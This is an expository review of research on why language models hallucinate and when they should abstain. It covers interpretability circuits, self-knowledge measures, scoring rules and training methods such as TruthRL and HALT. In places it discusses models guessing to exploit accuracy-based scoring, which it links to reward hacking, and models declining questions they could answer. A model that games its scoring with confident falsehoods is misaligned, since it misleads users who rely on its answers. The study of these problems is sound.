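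Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A "can't answer" pathway is active by default whenever someone asks a question. A familiar name activates "known entity" features, which suppress this pathway so the model can answer. The model answers when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays but declines when asked about Michael Batkin, an unknown person. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model said that he played chess.

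This arrangement can fail because a model may recognise a name without knowing the fact in question. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the title of a famous paper that he did not write. His name had activated the "known" features strongly enough to suppress the default refusal. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model declined to answer. This may explain some invented citations, since a model can recognise a well-known author's name without having reliably stored the titles of the author's papers.

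These circuits are only part of the explanation. The researchers had to amplify the features far beyond their normal strength to change Claude's behaviour, and activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make it decline the question about Jordan. The link between recognition and abstention also varies between models. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) asked a range of models about people and projects of varying fame. Many declined when the name was obscure, but one group always wrote a confident biography.

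Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a signal more closely tied to whether the answer was correct. They left out the questions that a small Gemma chat model declined and searched for directions whose activation differed between its right and wrong answers. The best one, active just before the answer began, separated the two with an AUROC of 0.732. In ordinary text, it responded to phrases such as "the cause of the fire remains under investigation".

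### Tests of self-knowledge

A signal can predict a model's errors without reflecting what the model remembers. Rare names and technical wording mark a question as hard for almost any model, and a model that uses only those cues to decide when to abstain will decline some questions it could have answered.

Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability but different training data. Each predicted its own successes slightly better than the other's. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) examined a model's hidden states early in its reasoning, before it had settled on an answer. After accounting for question difficulty, the paper found that these states did little to predict which questions the model would get right. They still distinguished right from wrong answers to the same question, which difficulty cannot explain.

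Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, asked models trivia questions and, in a separate conversation, asked whether they knew the answers. Simply counting how often the two responses agree would favour accurate models. A model that gets 90% of questions right and always claims to know will agree with itself 90% of the time. The researchers therefore used a measure from psychology:

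d′ = Φ⁻¹(hit rate) − Φ⁻¹(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of its correct answers that the model claimed to know, and the false-alarm rate is the share of its wrong answers that it claimed to know. Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A model gains nothing by always making the same claim. A score of 0 means the claims distinguish right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, and Park and colleagues treat about 1 as moderate and 2.5 as nearly perfect.

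Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a d′ of 0.95, GPT 5.2 had 0.94 and Gemini 3 Flash had 0.68. If confidence follows normal curves, a d′ of 0.95 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.75. The published rates imply that Claude claimed to know the answer to about 53% of the questions it got wrong, GPT to about 77% and Gemini to about 88%.

The researchers then fine-tuned five small open models, rewarding them for correct answers and for accurate claims about what they knew. The models' scores, which had ranged from 0.04 to 0.64, rose to between 0.89 and 1.02. The training also improved one model's claims about fictional facts it had only recently learned, so it probably did more than teach the model which topics sound familiar. However, all five finished close to the best commercial models and far below 2.5.

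A model's claim to know something may only imitate how people talk, so *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2026) tests models' decisions instead. In its "Delegate Game", a model sees how well a simulated teammate does on 50 questions, then decides whether to answer each new question itself or hand it to the teammate. Ackerman tested 17 models and found that their decisions reflected their own confidence even after controlling for obvious signs of difficulty, but the correlations reached only about 0.3 to 0.5 at best. Newer models generally did better.

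*Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, an interim report on the same game, shows that models delegated less successfully on factual questions than on reasoning questions. Eight of 11 models improved the team's accuracy on multiple-choice science questions by delegating, but only two did so on short factual questions. Some of the failures came from badly placed thresholds for delegating. Grok-3, for example, had one of the better signals but delegated too often.

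*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* offers more direct evidence that models can report on their internal states. When researchers inserted the representation of a concept into a model's activations, the model could sometimes notice and name the concept. The concept appeared nowhere in the text, so the model could not have inferred it from the wording of the prompt.

### Why a model answers when it carries a warning

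If a network contains signs that a question has no answer, something must stop those signs from producing an abstention. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) searched for the parts of the network responsible. They tested ten open chat models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks that mix answerable and unanswerable questions. The unanswerable questions in KUQ have no definite answer. Those in SQuAD 2.0 come with a passage that does not contain the answer, and those in MuSiQue are missing a document needed for the answer.

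They measured each model's leaning from the output layer's scores for the first token of its reply. Some tokens typically begin an abstention, such as the first token of "Don't know" or "Insufficient evidence", and the researchers treated all the others as the start of an answer. The commit-abstain margin is:

Δ = (highest score of any answering token) − (highest score of any abstaining token)

A model leans towards answering when the margin is zero or more, and towards abstaining when it is negative. In one unanswerable example, the margin was +3.25, which makes the leading answering token about 26 times as probable as the leading abstaining token. The sign of the margin matched whether the model then answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases.

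The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions better than chance for every model on every benchmark, with AUROCs from 0.640 to 0.913 and a mean of 0.811. Models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions on average, ranging from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst.

Because each layer adds its output to a running total, the researchers could split the margin into each component's contribution. They put an adjustable gate on each component and tuned the gates to widen the gap between answerable and unanswerable questions. They then pushed all the gates to open and, separately, to close, and counted a component as part of the circuit if its gate resisted. A typical circuit contained about 5% of a model's components.

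Components that promote answering tend to come earlier in the network than those that promote abstention. On unanswerable questions, the margin in favor of answering grew through roughly the first 80% of the layers, whether or not the model eventually abstained. When the model abstained, the margin then fell sharply below zero. When it answered, the margin kept rising until about 90% of the way through the layers, then dropped too little to become negative.

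Amplifying the late components up to threefold cut the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered from 29.6% to 19.7%, but it raised the share of answerable questions that they declined from 32.0% to 41.5%. Lowering the threshold for abstaining would have a similar effect. Even amplifying the late components a thousandfold did not eliminate the unsupported answers, whereas amplifying the answering components tenfold almost eliminated the unnecessary abstentions.

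The researchers got better results by training a separate small neural network, which they call a policy, to use the contributions of the circuit's components to decide whether to answer or abstain. The policy made the right decision 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the sign of the margin, and its AUROC was 0.864. A network of similar size that read randomly chosen components outside the circuit averaged only about 69%, so the useful information was concentrated in the circuit. On two benchmarks that the policy had not trained on, it beat the sign of the margin by 6.9 percentage points.

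Nguyen and colleagues conclude that hallucination is a failure of control, not knowledge. In their account, the network detects that it lacks an answer, but the correction is too late and too weak to change the reply. *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues less formally that a model has internal signs that its guess is unlikely to be right. It compares the model to a pupil who guesses in an exam because wrong answers are not penalized.

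The size of the improvement shows that models fail to use some of the signals they carry of their own ignorance. But most of the improvement came from fewer unnecessary abstentions, which fell from 32.0% to 12.7% of answerable questions. Going by the reported averages, the policy would still answer about a quarter of the unanswerable questions. Those errors could reflect a limit of the signal, since amplifying a component's output will not create a warning for a question where the component produces none.

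The study also does not test the usual kind of hallucination, a wrong answer to a question that has an answer, such as when someone was born. In two of the three benchmarks, the model could tell that the answer was missing by reading the supplied text, which is probably easier than noticing that a fact is missing from its billions of weights.

### The case that the signal is too weak

Yona and colleagues argue that the signal is the main limitation. They report that AUROCs for separating right from wrong factual answers cluster between 0.70 and 0.85 across methods and models. GPT-4 reached at most 0.79 on medical questions, and GPT-4o-mini reached 0.68 to 0.72 on biographies, which contain many obscure facts.

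Yona and colleagues also cite failures that a control problem would not obviously explain. Probes that detect falsehoods in one setting often generalise badly to others. Other researchers trained models to report when they had deliberately violated their instructions, but the effect did not carry over to hallucinations. Yona and colleagues suggest that no training can make a model report an error that it does not represent internally. This explanation is plausible but unproven, since the training might have failed for another reason.

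One simulation used a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of questions wrong and has a weak signal of its own ignorance, with an AUROC of 0.71. Reducing the error rate to 5% meant discarding 52% of the correct answers. The loss was about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85 and fell below 5% only at 0.95 or above. These losses depend heavily on what the 5% refers to. If it means false answers to 5% of all questions, a simple model with normal curves also gives a loss of 52%, and about 12% of the answers given would still be wrong. If it means that 5% of the answers given are wrong, the loss in that simple model rises to about 94%.

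A worked example shows why a respectable AUROC helps so little. Suppose a model would answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly if it had to answer them all. Suppose also that its confidence scores are normally distributed for both correct and wrong answers, with the same variance but a lower mean for the wrong ones. If the means are d standard deviations apart, the AUROC is Φ(d/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. An AUROC of 0.81 therefore corresponds to means 1.24 standard deviations apart.

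A threshold that lets through 1% of the wrong answers sits 2.33 standard deviations above their mean. This is also 1.08 standard deviations above the mean of the correct answers, so only 13.9% of those pass. The system then gives 83 correct answers and 4 wrong ones. Its coverage drops from 100% to about 9%, and its risk is still about 4.6%.

| Share of wrong answers let through | Correct answers given | Wrong answers given | Risk |
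|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 600 | 400 | 40% |
| 10% | 290 | 40 | 12% |
| 1% | 83 | 4 | 4.6% |
| 0.1% | 19 | 0.4 | 2.0% |

With an AUROC of 0.95, letting through 1% of the wrong answers would keep 300 correct ones, at a risk of 1.3%. That is a great improvement, but it would still withhold half of the model's correct answers.

The example takes its AUROC from the commit-abstain study, which measured a different and probably easier distinction. It also assumes that scores follow normal curves, which have no upper limit, so some wrong answers pass any threshold. If a real signal scored a large group of correct answers above every wrong one, a threshold could remove every error at useful coverage, even with a moderate AUROC. If some falsehoods scored as high as the best-known facts, as Guo and Li's memory theorem predicts, the result would be worse than in the table. Which case holds depends on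 the errors the model makes when it is most confident, and AUROC doesn't isolate those because it averages over the whole range of scores.

Yona and colleagues accept that better probes could reduce the number of correct answers a model withholds by abstaining, but they doubt that a single internal representation of truth covers the vast number of obscure facts. The two readings are partly compatible, because better control can recover information that a model carries but does not use, while the strength of that signal limits the improvement.

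### Expressing doubt instead of staying silent

Yona and colleagues propose that models should state their uncertainty instead of choosing between a plain answer and silence. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, each with 60% confidence, and is well calibrated. Abstaining on all of them avoids 40 errors but loses 60 correct answers. Saying "I think it's X, but I'm not sure" each time keeps the correct answers and warns the reader that any of the 100 could be wrong.

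A model's hedges inform the reader only if they vary with its confidence in each answer. Under the goal called "faithful uncertainty", "I am confident" should mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I am uncertain" should mean that it might well give a conflicting one. Its proponents consider this more achievable than eliminating errors, because the model's words have to match only its own internal state, not the world. Current models do this badly, often sounding certain about answers that change from one sample to the next.

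One objection is that people prefer decisive answers and find constant hedging tiresome. Yona and colleagues reply that a model could flag only the doubtful date in a biography or the doubtful line in a program. Errors made with high confidence are a harder problem. A model that gives the same false date every time would accurately reflect its internal state by stating that date without a hedge. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and say that only more knowledge can remove them.

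Hedging therefore has the same problem as abstention when the goal is zero hallucination. In the worked example, a model that used the strict threshold to decide which answers to state plainly would still state 4 falsehoods with confidence. It would also give the reader 913 hedged answers, 517 of them correct. The hedged answers would help someone who can check them easily, such as a researcher with a search engine, but would be much less useful to someone who has to act on a single answer.

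## How scoring decides when a model should answer

A confidence signal estimates how likely an answer is to be right. How high that estimate must be before the model should answer depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. C. K. Chow worked out this trade-off for recognition systems in 1970, and Kalai and colleagues apply it to language models.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. An answer with probability p of being right then earns, on average:

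p − L(1 − p)

Suppose a correct answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points and abstaining scores 0. An answer with probability p of being right scores p − L(1 − p) on average, so the model should answer only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). With no penalty for errors, the threshold is zero, and any guess with a chance of being right beats abstaining on average. A penalty of 1 puts the threshold at 50%, a penalty of 3 at 75% and a penalty of 9 at 90%. An answer with an 80% chance of being right scores an average of 0.8 points at L = 0, 0.6 at L = 1 and 0.2 at L = 3, but loses an average of 1 point at L = 9.

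Rewarding abstention can produce the same threshold as penalizing errors. If a correct answer scores 1 point, a wrong one 0 and an abstention 0.75, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being correct is above 75%. The threshold is the same if a wrong answer loses 3 points and an abstention scores 0. Kalai and colleagues reward abstention in their experiment because they consider this version easier to understand.

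### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Accuracy gives abstentions and errors the same score of zero, so a wrong answer carries no penalty relative to abstaining. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best policy under such grading, whatever the model believes about the answer, because at least one possible answer must have some chance of being right. Good calibration doesn't change this. If a model correctly estimates that its best guess on each of 1,000 questions has a 1% chance of being right, guessing will score about 10 points and produce about 990 false answers. A model that abstains on all of them will score zero and rank lower.

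To find out how common this grading is, Kalai and colleagues examined ten tests used in four influential leaderboards in mid-2025. They included GPQA (graduate-level science questions), SWE-bench (fixing real software), and Humanity's Last Exam (2,500 expert questions). Nine of the ten gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, in which another language model grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 points to a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations. "I don't know" could therefore score below a partly invented answer.

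*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) examines four benchmarks and finds that none rewards abstention. It adds that the incentive to guess is strongest in multiple-choice tests, where even random guesses earn points. With four options per question, a model that knows nothing scores about 25% by guessing and 0% by abstaining.

### The case that hallucination is not inevitable

In OpenAI's post, Kalai and colleagues list the inevitability of hallucination as a common misconception, arguing that hallucinations are avoidable "because language models can abstain when uncertain". Some questions will always be unanswerable because the information is unavailable or the wording is ambiguous, so a model that always answers will make some errors. Abstaining can remove those errors, and it may not require a very capable model. A small model that knows no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while a model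 that knows some has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct.

On this view, the main obstacle is that developers choose between models by their scores. Techniques that reduce hallucination often reduce accuracy too, so a developer who adopts one may see their model rank lower. Adding a specialised hallucination test does little to offset hundreds of tests that reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues therefore want developers to change how the main tests are scored.

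They also propose stating the scoring rule in the question, which they call an "open rubric", because a fixed, hidden penalty can't suit every use. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture by Kalai, gives the example of a score that Anthropic used in 2026, which adds a point for a correct answer and subtracts one for an error. This score rewards any guess with a better than even chance of being right, even though a wrong figure for an elevator's capacity matters much more than a wrong expansion of an acronym. When the rule is hidden, the choice of penalty determines whether a cautious model or a bold one scores higher. Stating the rule lets the same model guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high.

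### The open-rubric experiment

Kalai and colleagues tested the idea on four leading models of late 2025, using all 4,326 questions in SimpleQA. They compared each model's ordinary answers with a simple method for reducing hallucination, in which the model answered each question twice and then checked whether the answers were consistent. If they were, it gave the first answer. Otherwise, it abstained.

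The comparison covers prompts with and without the scoring rule. Each cell of the table gives the score without the consistency check, then the score with it.

| Model | Rule hidden, L = 0 | Rule hidden, L = 1 | Rule stated, L = 0 | Rule stated, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
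| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The score at L = 0 is accuracy. When the rule is hidden, both scores come from the same answers, so the error rate is the accuracy minus the score at L = 1. In that condition, the check cut Grok 4's errors from 47% of questions to 15%, but also cut its accuracy from 49% to 36%. A leaderboard based on accuracy would therefore give Grok 4 a lower score with the check, even though it made fewer errors. Many errors remained after the check, probably because a model can give the same false answer twice. Of the answers the models still gave, about 13% of Gemini 3 Pro's and 37% of Claude's were wrong.

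Penalizing errors was enough to make the check worthwhile. At L = 1, the check raised every model's score even when the prompt did not mention the penalty. Stating the rule had a separate benefit because the models could adjust to it. Without the check, Grok 4's score at L = 1 rose from 0.02 to 0.22 when the prompt stated the rule. Claude's accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when the prompt told it never to abstain.

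The gains in the column for a stated rule at L = 0 are weaker evidence. Abstaining is pointless when errors carry no penalty, so the researchers replaced the consistency check with a prompt that asked the model to pick the better of its two answers. Those gains show that two attempts are slightly better than one, but they don't show that a method for reducing hallucination also improves accuracy.

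Kalai and colleagues also retested the two smaller OpenAI models whose earlier results had shown how accuracy can favour guessing. When the prompt stated no scoring rule, o4-mini was again more accurate than GPT-5-mini, by 20.6% to 16.0%. When the prompt said that errors carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini was more accurate, by 21.8% to 20.2%, but its error rate rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. Only about 9% of its extra answers were correct, so it had mostly been abstaining on questions it would have got wrong.

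At the higher penalties, L = 3 and L = 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, even though the prompt stated the rule. Always answering "I don't know" would have scored higher. A score below zero means that more than 25% of the answers given were wrong at L = 3, and more than 10% at L = 9. Kalai and colleagues describe this as strong overconfidence.

### Errors that the rule accepts

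Even a perfectly calibrated model that follows the rule exactly will make errors. Suppose it is asked 1,000 questions, and its confidence in its best answers is spread evenly between 0% and 100%.

| Penalty L | Threshold | Correct answers given | Wrong answers given | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 375 | 125 | 25% |
| 3 | 75% | 219 | 31 | 12.5% |
| 9 | 90% | 95 | 5 | 5% |
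| 99 | 99% | 10 | 0.05 | 0.5% |

The best available policy at L = 9 still makes 5 errors, because withholding any of those 100 answers would lower the expected score. A higher penalty reduces errors further, but it also removes most of the correct answers. To make almost no errors at useful coverage, the model would have to be almost certain, and right to be, about a large share of the questions, which depends on its knowledge and its confidence signal. Better scoring can therefore justify a claim to eliminate hallucination in the practical sense, to within a stated tolerance, but not a claim of zero errors at useful coverage.

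Real models also have to estimate p, and stating a penalty in the prompt does not correct a bad estimate. Suppose a model is 95% confident in a group of answers but only 80% of them are right. At L = 9, its estimate justifies answering, but it loses an average of 1 point per answer. Training with such penalties, rather than only stating them in the prompt, might improve the estimate.

### Whether models follow a stated penalty

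In the experiment by Kalai and colleagues, the models abstained more as the threshold rose in all cases but one. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) found a much weaker response in *Honesty over Accuracy*. They told 11 leading models about penalties of between 1 and 100 points for wrong answers to questions in school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of the questions wrong. With 1 point for a correct answer and a penalty of 100 for a wrong one, a model that answers everything and is right 90% of the time averages −9.1 points per question.

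This failure could mean that the models overestimate their chances, or that they don't apply the threshold to their estimates. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found signs of both. They asked models to state their confidence and varied the penalty from 0.1 to 100, but neither the models' confidence nor their willingness to answer changed much. They then applied the L/(1 + L) rule to the stated confidence instead of letting the models decide whether to answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, this improved the scores of all ten models at penalties of 10 or more. GPT-5-nano's penalty-adjusted score, for example, rose from −0.69 to just below zero.

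Wang and colleagues conclude that models can often estimate their own uncertainty but fail to act on it. Their results also show that the estimates were poor. Even when the researchers applied the rule for them, all ten models scored below zero, so always abstaining would have been better. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy ranged from 47 to 85 percentage points across models. Humanity's Last Exam is meant to be extremely hard, so the estimates would probably be better on easier questions.

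A model can also abstain more often without following the threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four small open models on short factual questions, using the wording of Kalai and colleagues. At a threshold of 75%, adding an instruction to reply only with the answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that instruction, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, the same increase made the models abstain slightly less.

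If a model's confidence in an answer stays the same, it should never decline a question at a low threshold and answer it at a higher one. One model did this on 40% of the questions. Even when Moon gave the models the probability that an answer was right, so that they only had to compare two numbers, their choices barely depended on the threshold.

Moon's main models had 3 to 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial ones, so the results don't contradict the stronger response that Kalai and colleagues saw. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) also argues, from experiments on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, that confidence affects abstention in some models. But a model can use its confidence and still apply the wrong threshold. In one experiment that Moon summarises, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions even though its instructions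 set the threshold at only 10%.

### The objection that no incentive can work

A more radical reply, from Ackermann and Emanuilov's *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025), is that incentives can't teach a language model when to abstain. They argue that models represent only statistical associations between tokens, so a model can't detect when it lacks a fact. Token probability reflects how familiar a continuation is, which doesn't establish whether the model knows the fact or whether the continuation is true. They also argue that a model has to produce some continuation, so it can't withhold an answer. They conclude that only an external system can eliminate hallucination, by checking each claim against a structured store of facts and forcing the model to abstain when a claim fails the check.

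The argument goes too far, since models can learn to produce "I don't know" and contain signals that predict their errors well above chance. Even a purely statistical signal can be useful if unfamiliar answers are more often wrong. But the objection does identify a limit of incentives, because a higher penalty gives a model no new way to distinguish a false statement from an equally familiar true one.

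It is also unclear how much hallucination comes from incentives. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and rewards for guessing as causes, but don't separate them experimentally. It proposes separating them by comparing questions about obscure but real subjects with questions that have no answer. The size of each cause matters because better scoring can remove only the guesses that a model can recognise as guesses.

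### What happens when nobody states the penalty

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely give a confidence threshold, so tests with a hidden rule are closer to ordinary use. A person who asks for a birthday might be settling a bet or checking a hospital patient's identity. The model has to infer from context how much an error would matter, and an open-rubric test does not measure that ability. Sorting responses into correct answers, errors and abstentions also leaves out hedged answers such as "I would guess..." and treats all errors as equally bad. Kalai and colleagues suggest that hidden-rule tests with penalties suited to each context could measure how well models judge the seriousness of errors, although those penalties would be hard to set.

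### Changes in scoring since the proposal

Some newer tests do penalize errors. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of factual knowledge, cites Kalai and colleagues as a reason to score a wrong guess below an abstention. According to its publisher, Artificial Analysis, its current net score runs from −100 to 100 and is zero when a model gives as many wrong answers as right ones. This corresponds to L = 1. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) evaluates products that look up documents before answering, using a penalty of 4, which sets the threshold at 80%. It does not tell the products about the penalty, because it aims to measure how they behave as sold.

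The main leaderboards have changed less. Artificial Analysis includes AA-Omniscience in its overall Intelligence Index, but as the writer Sebastian Raschka explains, accuracy on the test makes up 10% of version 5.0 of the index, while avoiding hallucination makes up only 5%.

One prominent tester has moved towards encouraging guesses. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page describes its version of a 1,000-question test that Google developed from SimpleQA. Google's own score is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. Under that formula, an extra answer raises the score if its chance of being right is more than half the current score. A model scoring 70% should therefore guess whenever it is more than 35% confident, and the threshold can never exceed 50%.

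Epoch AI reports plain accuracy instead. Since 27 August 2026 it has also told models that there is no penalty for being wrong and that a guess is more useful than "I don't know". These instructions are an open rubric with L = 0. Before the change, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 2%, which made their accuracy hard to compare. The models it retested declined an average of 15% of questions before the change and under 1% after it. As Kalai and colleagues intended, the rubric keeps models from scoring lower because they declined questions they could have answered, but it doesn't reward developers for a model that abstains when it is likely to be wrong.

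## Training a model to abstain, and withholding its answers from outside

Stating a penalty in the prompt often does little to change when a model abstains. Developers can instead train the model to abstain, or use selective answering, in which the model answers every question and a separate program withholds the answers with low confidence scores.

### Fine-tuning on the model's own failures

Ordinary fine-tuning on questions and correct answers can increase hallucination, because it pushes hardest toward the answers to which the model assigns the lowest probability. A correct token with a probability of 1% adds 4.6 to the training loss, while one at 90% adds only 0.1. If the model never learned the fact, fine-tuning trains it to state something its weights do not support. Huang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating Hallucinations from Knowledge Misalignment in Large Language Models*,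 call this mismatch between the training answers and the model's knowledge one of the main causes of hallucination.

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on correct answers to factual questions and compared its performance on four question sets before and after. On average, wrong answers rose from 53% of questions to 75%, correct answers fell from 32% to 25%, and abstentions fell from about 15% to zero.

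*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early remedy. It puts every training question to the model once and compares the model's answer with the reference answer. If the two match, it adds "I am sure" to the reference answer, and if not, it adds "I am unsure". It then fine-tunes the model on the result. This version still trains the model to state the reference answers to questions it got wrong, although with "I am unsure" attached. A variant replaces those answers with an expression of uncertainty.

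They scored models by average precision, which is high when a model is more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. On a multiple-choice exam, a LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters scored 69 after R-Tuning and 52 after ordinary fine-tuning. On exam subjects absent from its training, it scored 77 after R-Tuning and 67 after ordinary fine-tuning. But on one set of unfamiliar factual questions, a 7-billion-parameter model scored lower after R-Tuning (75) than after ordinary fine-tuning (78).

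Wei and colleagues built a stricter version for comparison. They sampled 256 answers to each training question and changed the label to "I don't know" only if all 256 were wrong. The resulting model abstained far too often. The original model had solved 83% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but the new one declined 91% of them and solved 2.4%. Nearly three-quarters of the answers it gave were wrong. The abstention labels were probably not the only cause of the drop, since fine-tuning on correct answers alone also lowered the score to 16%. Training on step-by-step reasoning that the model had written itself kept the score at about 80%, so much of the drop may have come from teaching the model to answer without reasoning step by step.

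The labels also describe the model as it was before training. During training, it may become able to answer some questions marked "I don't know" and unable to answer others it used to get right. *REIN* (2026) therefore samples several answers to each question from the current model throughout training, and penalizes an abstention if another attempt succeeded. The method treats the results as an estimate of what the model can currently produce, which doesn't establish whether a fact is missing from the weights.

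Too many abstention labels can harm a model even if each one is accurate. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) taught a small IBM model to abstain before training it further with rewards. When they relabelled the competition mathematics problems it had failed as abstentions, it ended with 21% right and 34% wrong. It ended with 35% right and 26% wrong when they instead relabelled a random 30% of the training answers. They suspect that the first method put so many abstentions in the training data that the model never recovered. Their test had only about 100 questions, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

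### Abstaining on part of an answer

Two later methods work on units smaller than a whole answer. Seal, by Huang and colleagues, adds a "reject" token to the model's vocabulary. During fine-tuning, the model can put probability on this token instead of having to make an unfamiliar correct token likely. According to *PRISM* (2026), which compares its method with Seal, the training objective also discourages rejection where the model could have predicted correctly. When the model later writes an answer, the decoding procedure checks the reject token's probability at each step and penalizes continuations where it is high. Huang and colleagues report fewer hallucinations with three models on six sets of questions.

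*High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* (Franzmeyer, Sravankumar et al., 2026) rewrites the training answers so that they contain only what the model can already produce. The pretrained model first drafts a reply to each training prompt. Another model splits the draft into statements or steps, and a large evaluator model checks them against a Wikipedia article or a worked solution. In a biography, where the statements are largely independent, HALT deletes the false ones. In a mathematical solution, where each step depends on the last, it replaces everything from the first error onwards with "Unsure from here".

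HALT lets a developer make the model more or less cautious by choosing which drafts to train on. It samples several drafts for each prompt and ranks them by the share of correct statements. Training on edited versions of the worst drafts makes the model cautious, and training on the best makes it more forthcoming. The developer has to choose before training, so each level of caution requires a separate training run.

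At its most cautious setting, the method in *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* raised the share of Llama 3 70B's statements that were correct from 51% to 87% across biographies, mathematics, medicine and programming. About one statement in eight was still wrong, even though the replies were only 53% as complete as those after ordinary fine-tuning. These figures include some noise from the evaluator, which the paper reports mislabelled between 0.27 and 1.14 statements per reply, depending on the subject.

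### Rewarding abstention

Reinforcement learning does not need fixed labels. The model answers each training question several times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more probable. TruthRL, a method from Wei and colleagues, scores a correct answer +1, an abstention 0 and a false answer −1. This penalty of 1 for a false answer sets the confidence threshold for answering at 50%.

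TruthRL compares each attempt with the others at the same question:

advantage = (score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. If one attempt is false and the other is an abstention, their scores of −1 and 0 become advantages of −1 and +1, so the model learns to abstain. If one attempt is correct and the other is an abstention, the advantages are +1 and −1, so the model learns to answer. Training for accuracy alone scores both false answers and abstentions at −1, so it does not teach the model to abstain rather than answer falsely.

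The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over the four question sets. The model was given no documents. The last two columns are calculated from the published accuracy and hallucination rates.

| Method | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 62% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% | 75% |
| R-Tuning (Wei and colleagues' version) | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 63% |
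| Reinforcement learning for accuracy | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 63% |
| TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 40% |

R-Tuning made the model abstain on nearly half of the questions, but its remaining answers were no more reliable than before. TruthRL made the model abstain about as often and cut the risk of a wrong answer by more than a third, with almost no loss of correct answers. When the model could read relevant documents, TruthRL reduced wrong answers on one question set from 43.5% to 19.4% and raised correct answers from 48.8% to 56.6%. It also preserved the model's performance on GSM8K, a math benchmark.

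The model trained with TruthRL still gave false answers to 15.5% of a set of hard questions that almost no method answered correctly, and it abstained on the other 84.5%. *KARL* (2026) argues that rewards like TruthRL's also make models refuse questions they could answer.

### Training a model to state its confidence

A fixed penalty for false answers builds one confidence threshold into the model, but users differ in how much error they can tolerate. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, tried to train one model that would follow any threshold. They drew a random threshold t for each training question, stated it in the prompt and deducted t/(1 − t) points for a false answer. In preliminary experiments, the model abstained about equally often whatever the threshold, and it abstained too often even when false answers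 carried no penalty.

They then trained the model to give an answer together with a probability p that the answer was correct. A program outside the model withholds the answer if p is below the user's threshold. To find a suitable reward, they averaged the score the system would earn over all thresholds from 0 to 1. The result, where v is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, is:

reward = 2pv − p²

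Under this reward, the model does best on average by stating its honest probability. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% scores 0.49 on average, stating 90% scores 0.45 and stating 100% scores 0.40. The formula also equals v − (p − v)², so the model gains both by answering correctly and by stating a probability close to the outcome.

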